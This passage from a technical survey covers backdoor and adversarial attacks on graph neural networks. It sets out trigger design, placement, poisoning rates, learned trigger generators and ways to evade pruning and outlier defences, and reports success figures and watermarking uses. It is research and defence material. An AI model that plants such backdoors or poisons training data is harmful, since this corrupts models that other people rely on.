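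By default, Zhang and colleagues used an Erdős–Rényi trigger with a density of 0.8 and a poisoning rate of 5%. The trigger had 20% as many nodes as the average graph, rounded up. Besides the Twitter model, they attacked one that labels a Bitcoin transaction as illicit or licit based on the transactions it exchanges money with, and one that assigns a researcher to one of three fields of physics based on their collaborators (COLLAB).

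| Data | Average nodes | Average density | Trigger nodes | Expected trigger edges | Poisoned training graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 11.5 | 0.34 | 3 | 2.4 | 22 of 438 |
| Twitter | 63.1 | 0.52 | 13 | 62.4 | 49 of 987 |
| COLLAB | 73.5 | 0.51 | 15 | 84 | 166 of 3,321 |

Twitter graphs have 63.1 nodes on average, so a trigger of 20% of that size has 13 nodes after rounding up. These form 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs, and at a density of 0.8 about 62 of the pairs are joined by an edge. Poisoning 5% of the 987 training graphs alters about 49. The attacker picks from both classes, so roughly half of those already have the label "genuine" and only about 24 labels become false.

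The change to each graph is small too. An average Twitter graph has about 1,960 pairs of nodes, and an edge joins just over half of them. Writing the trigger over 13 random nodes adds about 30 edges and deletes about 8, which changes 2% of the pairs. Each chosen node gains about three edges on average, in addition to the roughly 32 it already has. In these tests, each node's only feature was its number of edges, so the model had to detect the trigger from changes of this size.

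#### Three ways to draw a random graph

An Erdős–Rényi generator joins each pair of nodes independently with probability $p = \rho$. The number of edges varies from draw to draw, but the density is $\rho$ on average. If a draw has no edges, the attacker draws again.

A small-world generator starts from a ring where each node is linked to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with $k = \lceil (t-1)\rho \rceil$. It then goes through the edges and, with a set probability, moves one end of each to a random node. If that probability is low, the graph keeps the ring's tight local clusters and gains a few long-distance shortcuts, much like a real social network.

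Preferential attachment builds the graph one node at a time. It starts from $k$ nodes without edges, and each new node links to $k$ existing ones, with a preference for those that already have many links. A few hubs emerge as a result. The $t-k$ new nodes bring $k$ edges each, so the attacker sets $k(t-k)$ equal to the desired number of edges, $\rho\,t(t-1)/2$, and solves for $k$:

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{t - \sqrt{t^2 - 2t(t-1)\rho}}{2} \right\rceil.$$

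With 13 nodes, $k(t-k)$ is at most 42, so the density can't exceed 0.54. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the three generators at a density of 0.4 instead of the default 0.8.

### How much of the success comes from the backdoor?

The attack success rate is the share of graphs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. The model would make some of these errors anyway, so Zhang and colleagues also measured the rate when the trigger was missing from the training graphs, the test graphs or both.

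| Trigger present in | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graphs | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Training graphs only | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Test graphs only | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Training and test graphs | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The backdoor is most clearly successful on Twitter. When fake users' graphs contained the trigger, a clean model classified 24% of them as genuine, and the backdoored model classified 82% as genuine. On COLLAB, a clean model assigned the target label to 52% of the graphs with the trigger, and the backdoor raised this to 75%, a gain of only 23 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that the trigger makes the model less accurate, and that its errors favour the target class because that class has the most training graphs. On Bitcoin, the backdoor added 27 points.

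Accuracy on clean graphs fell by two or three percentage points, such as from 71% to 69% on Twitter, which an owner could easily overlook. The attack succeeded more often with larger triggers, denser triggers and higher poisoning rates. On Twitter, a trigger of 19 nodes, or 30% of the average graph, succeeded 90% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by three points.

These trends suggest using a large complete graph, with an edge between every pair of nodes, as the trigger, but a defender could search for one. Random triggers are harder to find. Even when Zhang and colleagues gave a dense-subgraph search the trigger's size, it identified the trigger in only 5% of the Twitter graphs. They also tried randomized subsampling, a defence that takes a vote over many random samples of a graph's node pairs. It worked better against small triggers than large ones.

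### Does the trigger have to be rare?

Zhang and colleagues reason that the trigger should be unique among the clean graphs, because the model can then associate it with the target label more easily. Some of their results fit this. Erdős–Rényi triggers did better than small-world and preferential-attachment triggers on all three datasets, perhaps because those two kinds look more like parts of real networks.

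The attack also succeeded less often when the trigger was as dense as the graphs around it. Random edges were deleted from the Twitter graphs to give average densities between 0.1 and 0.5, and the graphs were then attacked with a trigger of density 0.3. Success generally fell as the graphs became denser, but there was a local low point at 0.3. Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2021), in *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks based on Backdoor Attacks*, saw a similar dip on COLLAB. Their models recognised an Erdős–Rényi trigger least reliably when its density was 0.5, close to the graphs' own density of 0.51.

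Two details weaken the comparison of generators. By the formula above, a 13-node preferential-attachment trigger with a nominal density of 0.4 has 36 edges and an actual density of 0.46. This is closer to the Twitter graphs' density and could explain part of the trigger's lower success. The small-world generator moved each edge with a probability of 0.8, so little of the ring can have survived, and its triggers were probably not much more realistic than the Erdős–Rényi ones.

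The ranking also doesn't hold everywhere. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) relied on it in choosing Erdős–Rényi triggers to attack federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. But when *Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023) compared triggers in that setting, a small-world trigger had the highest success rate for graph classification with a GCN, 82%.

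#### The three-node trigger

The Bitcoin result is hard to reconcile with the idea of a rare trigger. The trigger has three nodes, so it can only be a single edge, a path of two edges or a triangle. At a density of 0.8, the generator draws a triangle about 52% of the time and a path about 39%.

Both shapes are common in clean graphs. The central transaction is linked to every other node, so it forms a path with any two of its neighbours, and a triangle if those two are also linked. A graph of average size and density has about 21 edges, of which ten or eleven connect to the central transaction, and each of the remaining ten or so completes a triangle. Yet the attack succeeded 78% of the time. The explanation for the ranking of generators doesn't apply here either, because three nodes are too few for hubs or local clusters, and preferential attachment always produces the two-edge path.

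#### What the model seems to learn

The model may learn a looser pattern than one particular subgraph. In another test on Twitter, Zhang and colleagues drew a new random trigger for every poisoned training graph and every test graph. The attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 82% for a fixed trigger. They suspect that the random triggers resemble each other and may even be isomorphic, meaning identical except for the order of the nodes.

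Identical triggers must be extremely rare at this size. There are about $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ ways to place 62 edges among 78 pairs, and at most 13!, or 6.2 billion, of them are copies of the same graph, so there are at least 2.7 million different graphs. The triggers all have the same density, so the model probably responds to a group of nodes with unusually many links among them. This would also explain the dip at equal densities, where overwriting leaves the number of links about the same.

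Zheng and colleagues tested whether rare shapes make better triggers by trying every connected shape of three or four nodes. In NCI1, another set of molecules, they found no triangles, four-node cycles or denser shapes, and these worked better as triggers than the shapes that do occur. But on DBLP_v1, which consists of publication networks, the best trigger against a GCN was a common shape with four nodes and three edges, which succeeded 67% of the time. This shape occurred about 33 times per graph in the target class and 9 times in the other class.

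A trigger should probably be rare outside the target class. A shape typical of the target class is evidence for the target label even before any poisoning. This may partly explain the Bitcoin result, where the trigger alone raised a clean model's rate from 40% to 51%.

The same experiments support the idea that models learn triggers only approximately. A GCN trained on AIDS graphs with a triangle as the trigger gave the target label to 84.1% of test graphs with a triangle and 84.6% of those with a four-node cycle.

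### Where to put the trigger

Zhang and colleagues normally chose at random which nodes to overwrite. They also tried the nodes with the most links, those with the fewest, and a group with as many links among its members as possible. The table gives the success rates.

| Nodes overwritten | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Most links | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
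| Fewest links | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Densely connected group | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.76 |

On Twitter, a trigger in a densely connected group was almost useless. Its success rate was 0.28, no higher than in the earlier test where only the training graphs had the trigger. This is probably because writing a dense trigger over a dense group changes the graph little.

However, COLLAB graphs are about as dense, and placement made almost no difference there. This may be because a joint paper links all its authors to each other, so the densest group in a researcher's network may already be complete. Writing the trigger over a complete group deletes about a fifth of its links, which leaves a different kind of visible mark.

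Xu, Xue and Picek (2021), in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, chose trigger positions using GNNExplainer, which estimates how much each part of a graph contributes to a model's prediction. They placed Erdős–Rényi triggers on the most important nodes, the least important nodes or random nodes. The table gives success rates on molecules (Mutagenicity) and Facebook activity. GraphSAGE is a GNN that combines information from a sample of each node's neighbours.

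| Data | Victim | Random | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | GIN | 98.2% | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| Mutagenicity | GraphSAGE | 79.7% | 73.6% | 82.2% |
| Facebook | GIN | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Facebook | GraphSAGE | 64.2% | 67.2% | 69.6% |

Placing the trigger on the most important nodes usually worked worst. Xu, Xue and Picek think a trigger there destroys the structure the model uses to tell the classes apart, so the model has to devote more of its capacity to learning the classes and less to learning the trigger. Placing the trigger on the least important nodes worked about as well as placing it on random ones against GIN, and up to five points better against GraphSAGE.

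That gain is small, and the attack is much more demanding because the attacker now needs a trained model to explain. *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack* (Xu, Abad and Picek, 2023) points out that GNNExplainer also computes gradients through that model. The method therefore fits the definition of a non-gradient attack only if the attacker runs it on a surrogate. The 2021 paper argues that triggers on unimportant nodes are harder to detect, but it doesn't test this with a detector. The 2023 paper applies the idea to triggers made of node features in citation networks and again finds that the least important positions generally work better.

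The best position for the trigger also depends on the victim's architecture. In federated tests by Liu and colleagues, placing triggers according to the nodes' degree or clustering helped against a GCN, but random placement worked better against a GAT and GraphSAGE. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture therefore has little reason to use a more elaborate method than random placement.

### Overwriting links or adding nodes

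Overwriting assumes that the attacker can delete links as well as add them, and that any pattern of links makes a valid graph. The second assumption fails for molecules, because each atom can form only a limited number of bonds. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, point out that real chemistry software checks every molecule before training. Their version of this check accepts a record only if its text formula is chemically valid and describes the same molecule as the graph.

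Several published graph backdoors lost much of their success under the check, because it rejected many poisoned molecules before they reached the model and many test molecules with the trigger. Random overwriting ignores chemistry, so the success rates above for AIDS, NCI1 and Mutagenicity probably overstate the danger to a real laboratory. However, Nguyen and colleagues also built an attack that passes the check by attaching a chemically valid fragment with a single bond. They choose the fragment by how closely the resulting molecule resembles those in the target class, which requires no model.

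In *BadImplant*, Khan, Miah and Bi (2026) also attach the trigger instead of overwriting existing nodes, so all the original nodes and links stay in place, but their trigger is still an Erdős–Rényi graph. They plant several triggers in one model, each with its own target class, and report high success for every class. They say overwriting works badly for this purpose because it distorts the original graphs and the triggers interfere with each other. Attaching nodes is also more realistic on a social network, for the same reason as in node injection.

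### Random graphs as ownership marks

A backdoor can also help a model's owner detect theft. If someone steals the model and offers it as an online service, the owner can submit graphs with a secret trigger and see whether the service gives the planted answer. A backdoor planted for this purpose is a watermark, and checking it takes only ordinary queries.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues adapted Zhang and colleagues' attack on graph classifiers to watermark models. They trained ten models with the watermark and ten without it on the NCI1 dataset. The watermarked models gave the planted label to between 89.5% and 99.8% of the trigger graphs, and the others to between 0.7% and 14.9%. They estimate that an owner who sets the threshold at 53.5% would misjudge fewer than one model in 10,000. They used a complete graph as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 15%, because an owner doesn't have to hide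 the trigger from whoever trains the model.

Writing the trigger into real training graphs lowered accuracy on NCI1 from 77.1% to 74.8%. Writing it into newly generated random graphs instead avoided this drop, with accuracy at 77.9%, plausibly because no real molecule then has a false label.

*Watermarking Graph Neural Networks by Random Graphs* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2020) uses a different design for node classifiers. The trigger is a separate Erdős–Rényi graph whose nodes have random features and random labels. The owner trains the model on this graph along with the normal data and keeps the sequence of labels as a secret key. To check a suspect model, the owner submits the random graph and counts how many of the predicted labels match the key.

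Models without the watermark did about as well as guessing, matching 8% to 18% of the labels on Cora, which has seven classes, and 28% to 35% on PubMed, which has three. A model that guessed each label independently would have a one in 282 million chance of getting a whole ten-node key right with seven classes, and one in 59,000 with three. The watermark lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points on Cora and 2.3 on PubMed. It remained almost intact when Zhao and colleagues set half of the model's weights to zero. Further training on extra data did more damage to long keys, reducing a 100-node key on PubMed to 84% of its labels, while ten-node keys remained perfect.

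The model learned the key most easily when the random graph had no edges. Edges mix the random features of unrelated nodes, which makes it harder for the model to memorise each node's label. In this design the model recognises the nodes' features, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' attack it can use only the links.

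## What do learned triggers gain over random ones?

An attacker who uses a random trigger has no influence on how well the model learns it. To create a learned trigger, the attacker trains a surrogate model on poisoned data, adjusts the trigger based on how the surrogate responds, and repeats. This takes more computing and more knowledge of the data, but it usually raises the success rate. Papers that compare the two approaches often call the random trigger of Zhang and colleagues SBA, for subgraph-based backdoor attack.

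### Training a trigger in two loops

Most learned triggers come from a generator, a small neural network that takes a node or graph and outputs the links and features of a trigger for it. Two nested loops train the generator. The inner loop fits the surrogate to the poisoned data, as the owner will later fit the real model. The outer loop changes the generator so that the surrogate gives the target label to more inputs with triggers. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, a different team from RL-S2V's, write this for node classification as

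$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{i \in V_U} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(a(G_i, g_i)),\, y_t\big),$$

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i \in V_L} \ell\big(f_\theta(G_i),\, y_i\big) + \sum_{i \in V_P} \ell\big(f_\theta(a(G_i, g_i)),\, y_t\big).$$

Here $G_i$ is the part of the graph that the model $f_\theta$ uses to classify node $i$. The generator, with parameters $\phi$, makes the trigger $g_i$, and $a$ attaches it. The second line is the inner loop, which trains the model on labelled nodes $V_L$ with their true labels and on poisoned nodes $V_P$ with the target label $y_t$. The first line is the outer loop, which tries out triggers on the unlabelled nodes $V_U$.

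In a toy example, the surrogate has one weight $w$, the trigger has one feature $x$, and the surrogate gives the target label with probability $1/(1+e^{-wx})$. Both $w$ and $x$ start at 0.5, so the probability is 0.56. One inner gradient step of size 1 raises $w$ to 0.72 and the probability to 0.59. A random trigger would keep $x$ at 0.5, but a learned trigger also gets an outer step of the same size, which raises $x$ to 0.80 and the probability to 0.64. The larger $x$ also speeds up the owner's training, because the gradient for $w$ has $x$ as a factor, so the attacker may need fewer poisoned examples. But if real nodes have values of at most 0.6, a trigger with a value of 0.80 looks unusual. Capping $x$ at 0.6 would lower the probability to 0.61.

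The outer step needs the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the trigger. Such an attack doesn't use the victim's gradients, so it is non-gradient in the loosest sense but not in the stricter ones. In their survey of graph backdoors, Yang and colleagues also list control of the model and the loss function as requirements of UGBA, the attack by Dai, Lin and colleagues. That seems too strict, because UGBA's attacker only poisons the data and doesn't know the victim's architecture.

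### GTA: a trigger for each input

In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) designed GTA to fix two faults of a universal trigger. A single pattern can't suit every graph equally well, and a pattern that all the attacked graphs share is easy to find.

In the GTA scenario, the attacker publishes a pretrained GNN. The victim downloads it, adds a classifier and perhaps trains the whole system further. The attacker doesn't know the classifier, so GTA uses representations instead of labels. The attacker tries to bring the representation of a graph with a trigger close to those of real graphs in the target class, without changing the representations of clean graphs.

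To attack a graph, GTA does the following.

1. It picks a subgraph at random and encodes each of its nodes along with their surroundings.
2. The generator links two trigger nodes if their encodings, after a learned transformation, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. This measure is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The generator also computes new features for each node.
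3. GTA searches the graph for the subgraph that needs the fewest edge changes to become the trigger. It returns to the generator with this subgraph, since the trigger and its position depend on each other, and finally makes the replacement.

GTA approximates the inner problem by training the model for a few steps, then computing the trigger's gradient as if the model had taken one more step. Solving the problem exactly would require retraining the model after every change to the trigger.

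Xi and colleagues report success rates above 91.4% for graph classification and above 69.1% for node classification, with clean accuracy falling by less than 1.4% and 2.4% respectively. The attacker often needed only about 1% of the victim's training data. However, the inner loss, as printed, only compares the new model with the original one on clean graphs. The original model already minimises that loss, so following the formula literally would not plant a backdoor. Later attacks include the poisoned examples in the inner loss.

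GTA as first proposed also falls outside the definition of a non-gradient attack, because the attacker has the gradients of the model that the victim will use. The node-classification comparisons below instead use GTA to poison data for a model that someone else trains.

### UGBA: fewer poisoned nodes and triggers that fit in

Before designing UGBA, Dai and colleagues measured how many nodes the earlier attacks had to poison. They attacked GraphSAGE on OGB-arxiv, a citation network of about 169,000 papers in 40 classes, by attaching three-node triggers to randomly chosen papers. SBA-Samp and SBA-Gen are two versions of the random trigger.

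| Poisoned nodes | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 37.4% |
| 240 | 1.7% | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| 400 | 10.8% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| 800 | 34.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% |
| 2,400 | 75.5% | 85.9% | 94.8% |

They then deleted the 10% of edges whose endpoints had the least similar features. With 2,400 poisoned nodes, this reduced GTA's success rate from 94.8% to 1.4%, but SBA-Gen's only from 70.8% to 31.2%. The two experiments gave different success rates for SBA-Gen without pruning, although their settings were meant to be the same. Optimisation made the trigger both stronger and easier to remove. GTA's outer loop has no term that keeps a trigger's features close to its neighbours', so the features can drift like the $x$ of 0.80 above.

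UGBA makes two changes. It chooses the nodes to poison instead of drawing them at random, because several nodes from the same cluster teach the model much the same thing. It clusters the nodes and poisons representative ones. It also requires every edge $(u,v)$ inside a trigger, or between the trigger and its host, to satisfy

$$\text{sim}(u,v) \ge T,$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features and $T$ is a fairly high threshold that the attacker sets for each network. Pruning dissimilar edges then leaves the trigger in place.

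### DPGBA: triggers from the right distribution

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of feature vectors. The vectors (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a similarity of 1, yet a node with the second vector could stand out in a network where most values are below 3. A trigger can therefore match its host by UGBA's measure and still be an outlier.

DPGBA, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this with adversarial training. A second network learns to tell trigger nodes from real ones, and the generator learns to make triggers that this network classifies as real but that still produce the target label. The aim is to make trigger nodes resemble typical nodes in the whole graph, regardless of which node they are attached to.

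In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, a paper on a new defence, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether each fix worked. When they pruned dissimilar edges from the training graph, UGBA still succeeded 92% to 99.9% of the time on four networks. Removing outliers from the training graph cut UGBA's success rate to between 0% and 57%, but DPGBA's stayed at 90% or more.

### Random and learned triggers on the same nodes

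The same paper has the best recent comparison of random and learned triggers. For each network, all four attacks used three-node triggers, poisoned the same number of nodes and targeted a two-layer GCN. Each cell gives the success rate, then accuracy on clean nodes.

| Network | Poisoned nodes | SBA | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 49.8% / 83.1% | 97.9% / 75.9% | 94.1% / 79.2% | 94.4% / 80.7% |
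| PubMed | 40 | 28.6% / 85.1% | 94.5% / 82.1% | 91.8% / 82.3% | 95.2% / 83.4% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 47.3% / 66.1% | 93.7% / 62.7% | 99.0% / 66.0% | 92.3% / 65.5% |
| Flickr | 160 | 90.0% / 45.2% | 100% / 42.6% | 100% / 42.7% | 91.7% / 43.8% |

Averaged over the four networks, the random trigger succeeded 54% of the time and the learned triggers 93% to 97%. GTA had the highest average, slightly ahead of UGBA, so the later attacks improved resistance to particular defences more than raw success rate.

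Learned triggers also lowered ordinary accuracy more than random ones did. On Cora, GTA lowered the GCN's accuracy by 7.7 percentage points compared with training on a clean graph, and the random trigger lowered it by 0.1. Over all four networks, the average loss was 3.4 points for GTA, 2.1 for UGBA and 0.9 for DPGBA, and the random trigger caused none. An owner who knows what accuracy to expect might notice GTA on Cora, but probably not DPGBA.

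The exception is Flickr, where the random trigger came within two points of DPGBA, but even the unattacked GCN classified only about 45% of nodes correctly. A model that errs so often may give the target label to many nodes without any trigger, and the table has no trigger-free baseline to subtract.

### Choosing a trigger by counting

Motif-Backdoor, Zheng and colleagues' attack on graph classifiers, avoids the two loops. The attacker counts how often each connected pattern of three or four nodes occurs in the training graphs, separately for the target class and the others, and uses the counts to pick a fixed trigger, generally a rare pattern. The trigger is therefore neither random nor learned by gradient descent. Larger patterns might work better, but counting them quickly becomes too slow.

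Placing the trigger takes more knowledge. The attacker first narrows down the candidate nodes by their position in the graph, then removes them from the input of a surrogate model to see which ones matter. The attacker builds the surrogate from the victim's confidence scores. These scores must come from an earlier, clean version of the victim model, because the poisoned version doesn't exist yet when the attacker prepares the data.

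Zheng and colleagues report that Motif-Backdoor improved the success rate by 14.73% on average over five other attacks. It seems that looking at the data can supply much of what a random trigger lacks, at least for graph classification, where the trigger's shape matters. In node classification with three-node triggers, there are few shapes to choose from, so the attack has to rely more on features.

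### When the owner trains another way

A generator learns what works on the surrogate, so its triggers may fail on a model trained differently. Liu and Li (2025) tested this with three training methods in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*. Supervised learning uses labels throughout. Contrastive learning first trains the model without labels to recognise when two altered views come from the same graph. Prompt learning freezes a pretrained model and trains a small addition to its input.

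When GTA's triggers were trained with a supervised GCN as the surrogate, they succeeded 88.8% of the time on PubMed against another supervised GCN, but only 31.5% against a contrastive model and 21.3% against a prompt-based one. Against the prompt-based model, UGBA's success rate fell to 38.2% and DPGBA's to 19.6%. PubMed has three classes, so some of these rates are no better than guessing.

Liu and Li's own attack, CP-GBA, learns a set of triggers instead of a generator. It samples subgraphs around nodes of the target class, picks representative ones by clustering, and refines them in two loops with a prompt-based surrogate. To attack a node, it attaches the trigger most similar to that node. The results below are success rates and clean accuracies, averaged over eleven models from all three kinds of training.

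| Network | SBA | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | CP-GBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 50% / 57% | 50% / 57% | 63% / 59% | 44% / 60% | 96% / 64% |
| PubMed | 62% / 46% | 68% / 49% | 70% / 73% | 67% / 72% | 96% / 71% |
| Facebook | 22% / 70% | 41% / 67% | 65% / 67% | 48% / 66% | 94% / 68% |
| OGB-arxiv | 19% / 44% | 24% / 45% | 70% / 46% | 73% / 48% | 92% / 48% |

In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, GTA beat the random trigger by 48 points on Cora. Here GTA's lead disappears, and DPGBA does worse than random. UGBA keeps a clear lead on three of the four networks. The PubMed row is hard to interpret because SBA and GTA lowered clean accuracy there by more than 20 points, far more than in the other comparison.

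CP-GBA had an advantage in this test because its surrogate resembled some of the victims. The surrogate was a prompt-based model on top of a contrastively pretrained network, and the victims included both prompt-based and contrastively pretrained models, while the older attacks took their triggers from supervised surrogates. The theory behind CP-GBA is also weaker evidence than the measurements. Liu and Li prove that a GNN can be built to reach each of $d$ class labels, but they then assume that a trained GNN can reach every point in $d$-dimensional space.

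### Newer triggers for nodes and graphs

A trigger can adapt to each input without being learned. In *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) set each trigger by a formula that modifies existing features. The modified features must stay similar to the originals and keep a valid range and type, so a yes-or-no feature can't become 0.3. When the target is a whole graph, the attack changes the features of randomly chosen nodes and leaves all links alone. When the target is a single node, it changes important features and also deletes some of the node's links to weaken its neighbours' influence. A user of a social network might not be able to delete those links. Dong and colleagues report success above 94% even against randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over many altered copies of the input.

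On heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of node, the gain from learning a trigger depends on the victim model. *HeteroHBA*, by Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), trains a generator in two loops to produce a new node for each target, with suitable features and links. An earlier attack, HGBA, uses a fixed trigger. On ACM, a network of research papers, both attacks poisoned 5% of the papers. Against a GNN called HAN, HGBA succeeded 3%, 41% or 1% of the time, depending on the target class, while HeteroHBA succeeded about 99% of the time for all three classes. Against HGT, another GNN, HGBA succeeded 99.6%, 99.3% and 81.5% of the time, which left little room for improvement. HeteroHBA did slightly worse than HGBA on the first class, at 97.0%.

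#### Graph foundation models

A graph foundation model is a GNN pretrained on graphs from many fields so that others can adapt it to their own tasks. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*, attack such models with GFM-BA. The attacker doesn't know which classes the eventual user will have, so there is no target label to train for. GFM-BA instead selects widely spaced points among the model's node representations. A generator learns to make a three-node trigger that moves any node to any of these points, while keeping the trigger's features similar to the node's. After the model is deployed, the attacker tries a few triggers to find out which point leads to the desired label.

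GFM-BA's main rival, CrossBA, also learns its trigger but uses the same one everywhere. On Cora, with the foundation model GCOPE, both attacks always pushed nodes into a single class. When the attacker chose the class, CrossBA's success rate fell to 14.3% and GFM-BA's to 90.4%. Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes cut CrossBA's success rate at reaching any single class to 52.0% but left GFM-BA's at 100%.

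Luo and colleagues point out that GFM-BA leaves the pretrained model unchanged, so it can't harm the model's accuracy. But this also means the attacker has planted nothing in training, which makes the attack closer to evasion with a reusable generator. Anyone who can download the model and similar pretraining graphs could presumably train that generator, even if someone else published the model.

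### Fixed triggers in graph diffusion models

Backdoors in models that generate graphs have so far relied on fixed triggers. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (Wang, Karim and colleagues, 2025) attacks DiGress, which designs molecules. In training, DiGress randomly changes atoms and bonds until only a standard mix of types remains, and learns to reverse the process. The attacker writes an impossible fragment, such as three oxygen atoms joined by triple bonds, into some training molecules. These molecules keep the fragment at every step and end in a different mix. The attacker activates the backdoor by making the model start from that second mix. This requires control of both the fine-tuning and the random noise that starts each generation, which is much more access than data poisoning needs.

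With 5% of the training molecules poisoned, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on QM9, a set of small molecules, and 87% and 85% of the time on two sets of larger ones. An attack succeeds when the generated molecule is chemically invalid. A clean DiGress already produced 17% and 15% invalid molecules on the larger sets, so the backdoor added about 70 percentage points there. When the fragment was present only at the start of the noising process, the reported success rate was at most 5%, which is below the clean model's rate of invalid molecules, so the two figures can't have been counted in the same way.

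*BadGraph*, by Ye, Chen and Dai (2025), attacks models that generate molecules from text descriptions, and it needs only poisoned data. The attacker adds a fixed word or phrase to some training descriptions and a chosen fragment to the matching molecules, so the model learns to produce the fragment when that text appears. Success reached 50% with less than 10% of the data poisoned and passed 80% with 24%, though few attackers can alter a quarter of a training set. The molecules remain chemically valid, so a validity check wouldn't catch them.

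### When a random trigger is enough

For node classification, the main disadvantage of random triggers is that they require more poisoned nodes. In Dai and colleagues' OGB-arxiv results, SBA-Gen's random triggers need more than five times as many poisoned nodes as GTA's learned ones to succeed a third of the time, but only about twice as many to succeed 86% of the time. An attacker who can poison 2,400 papers unnoticed, 1.4% of that network, can use random triggers without a surrogate model and would gain only nine percentage points in success rate by using a generator instead.

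A random trigger is also a reasonable choice if the attacker can't guess how the owner will train the model, since GTA and DPGBA did no better on Cora in that case. Random triggers suit graph classification better than node classification, because the attacker can often overwrite a fifth of a graph, which gives the model a large pattern to learn. In node classification, a three-node trigger attached to a paper has to outweigh the paper's own features and those of its real neighbours. With random features and only 80 poisoned papers, such a trigger succeeded less than 0.1% of the time.

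## How do generative models produce adversarial nodes and graphs?

A trigger generator such as UGBA's depends on poisoned training data, but a similar network can produce fake nodes or altered features that an already trained model misclassifies. Once the generator is trained, it can attack each new target in a single pass. Most of the generators below learn from the gradients of the victim or of a surrogate, so the survey by Sun and colleagues mislabels these attacks when it classes generative attacks as non-gradient.

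### One loss with two parts

A generator $g$ takes a description of the target $t$, often with some random noise $z$, and outputs features, edges or both. The attacker adds this output to the graph, which gives $\tilde{G}$, and trains the generator to lower

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big(f(\tilde{G}), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}\big(g(t,z)\big).$$

The attack term is usually a margin like the bandit attack's loss, the score for the true class $y$ minus the highest other score, which is negative when the victim is wrong. The realism term grows as the output departs from real data, and $\lambda$ sets its weight in the total. Suppose the victim misclassifies with either of two fake nodes, one with a margin of −0.6 and a realism penalty of 0.5, the other with −0.2 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the totals are −0.35 and −0.15, so training favours the more damaging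 node. With $\lambda = 2$ they are 0.4 and 0, so it favours the more realistic one.

The realism term often comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other, as DPGBA does for triggers. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that its input is real, and the generator tries to raise that estimate for its own output. Keji and Dibbo (2026), in *Rethinking Generative Reconstruction Attacks against Graph Neural Network Models*, use a GAN to reconstruct private training graphs. The standard objective is

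$$\min_{g}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(g(z))\big)\big],$$

where $x$ is real data. If the discriminator gives a fake node a 10% chance of being real, the second term is −0.11. At 50%, where the discriminator is only guessing, it is −0.69.

A variational autoencoder's encoder turns an input into a probability distribution over short lists of numbers, called latent codes, and its decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution back into data. Training also keeps the distributions close to a standard bell curve. If an attack fails, the attacker can draw another code for the same input and try again with the new output.

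### Where the attack signal comes from

The realism term requires only real data, but the attack term depends on the victim. If the generator has weights $\phi$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}}{\partial f}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial \tilde{G}}\cdot\frac{\partial \tilde{G}}{\partial \phi}.$$

The middle factor is the victim's gradient with respect to its input. An attacker can read it from the victim or compute it on a surrogate. The attacker can also do without this gradient by training the generator with reinforcement learning, as G2A2C does, but this requires querying the victim.

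### Greedy-GAN: fake nodes and a discriminator

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, were among the first to attack a GCN by adding nodes. They write the enlarged graph as

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & B^{\top} \\ B & C \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{fake}} \end{bmatrix},$$

where $B$ holds the links between fake and real nodes and $C$ the links among the fake ones. The fake nodes start with no features and no links except to themselves. Their plain greedy attack computes the gradient of the attack term with respect to every possible new link and feature, adds the link and the feature with the largest entries, and repeats.

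As printed, the attack term is the highest score of any class minus the score of the true class. When the GCN classifies the target correctly, the two scores are the same, so the term and its gradient are both zero and can't guide the attack. The experiments presumably used the maximum over the wrong classes only.

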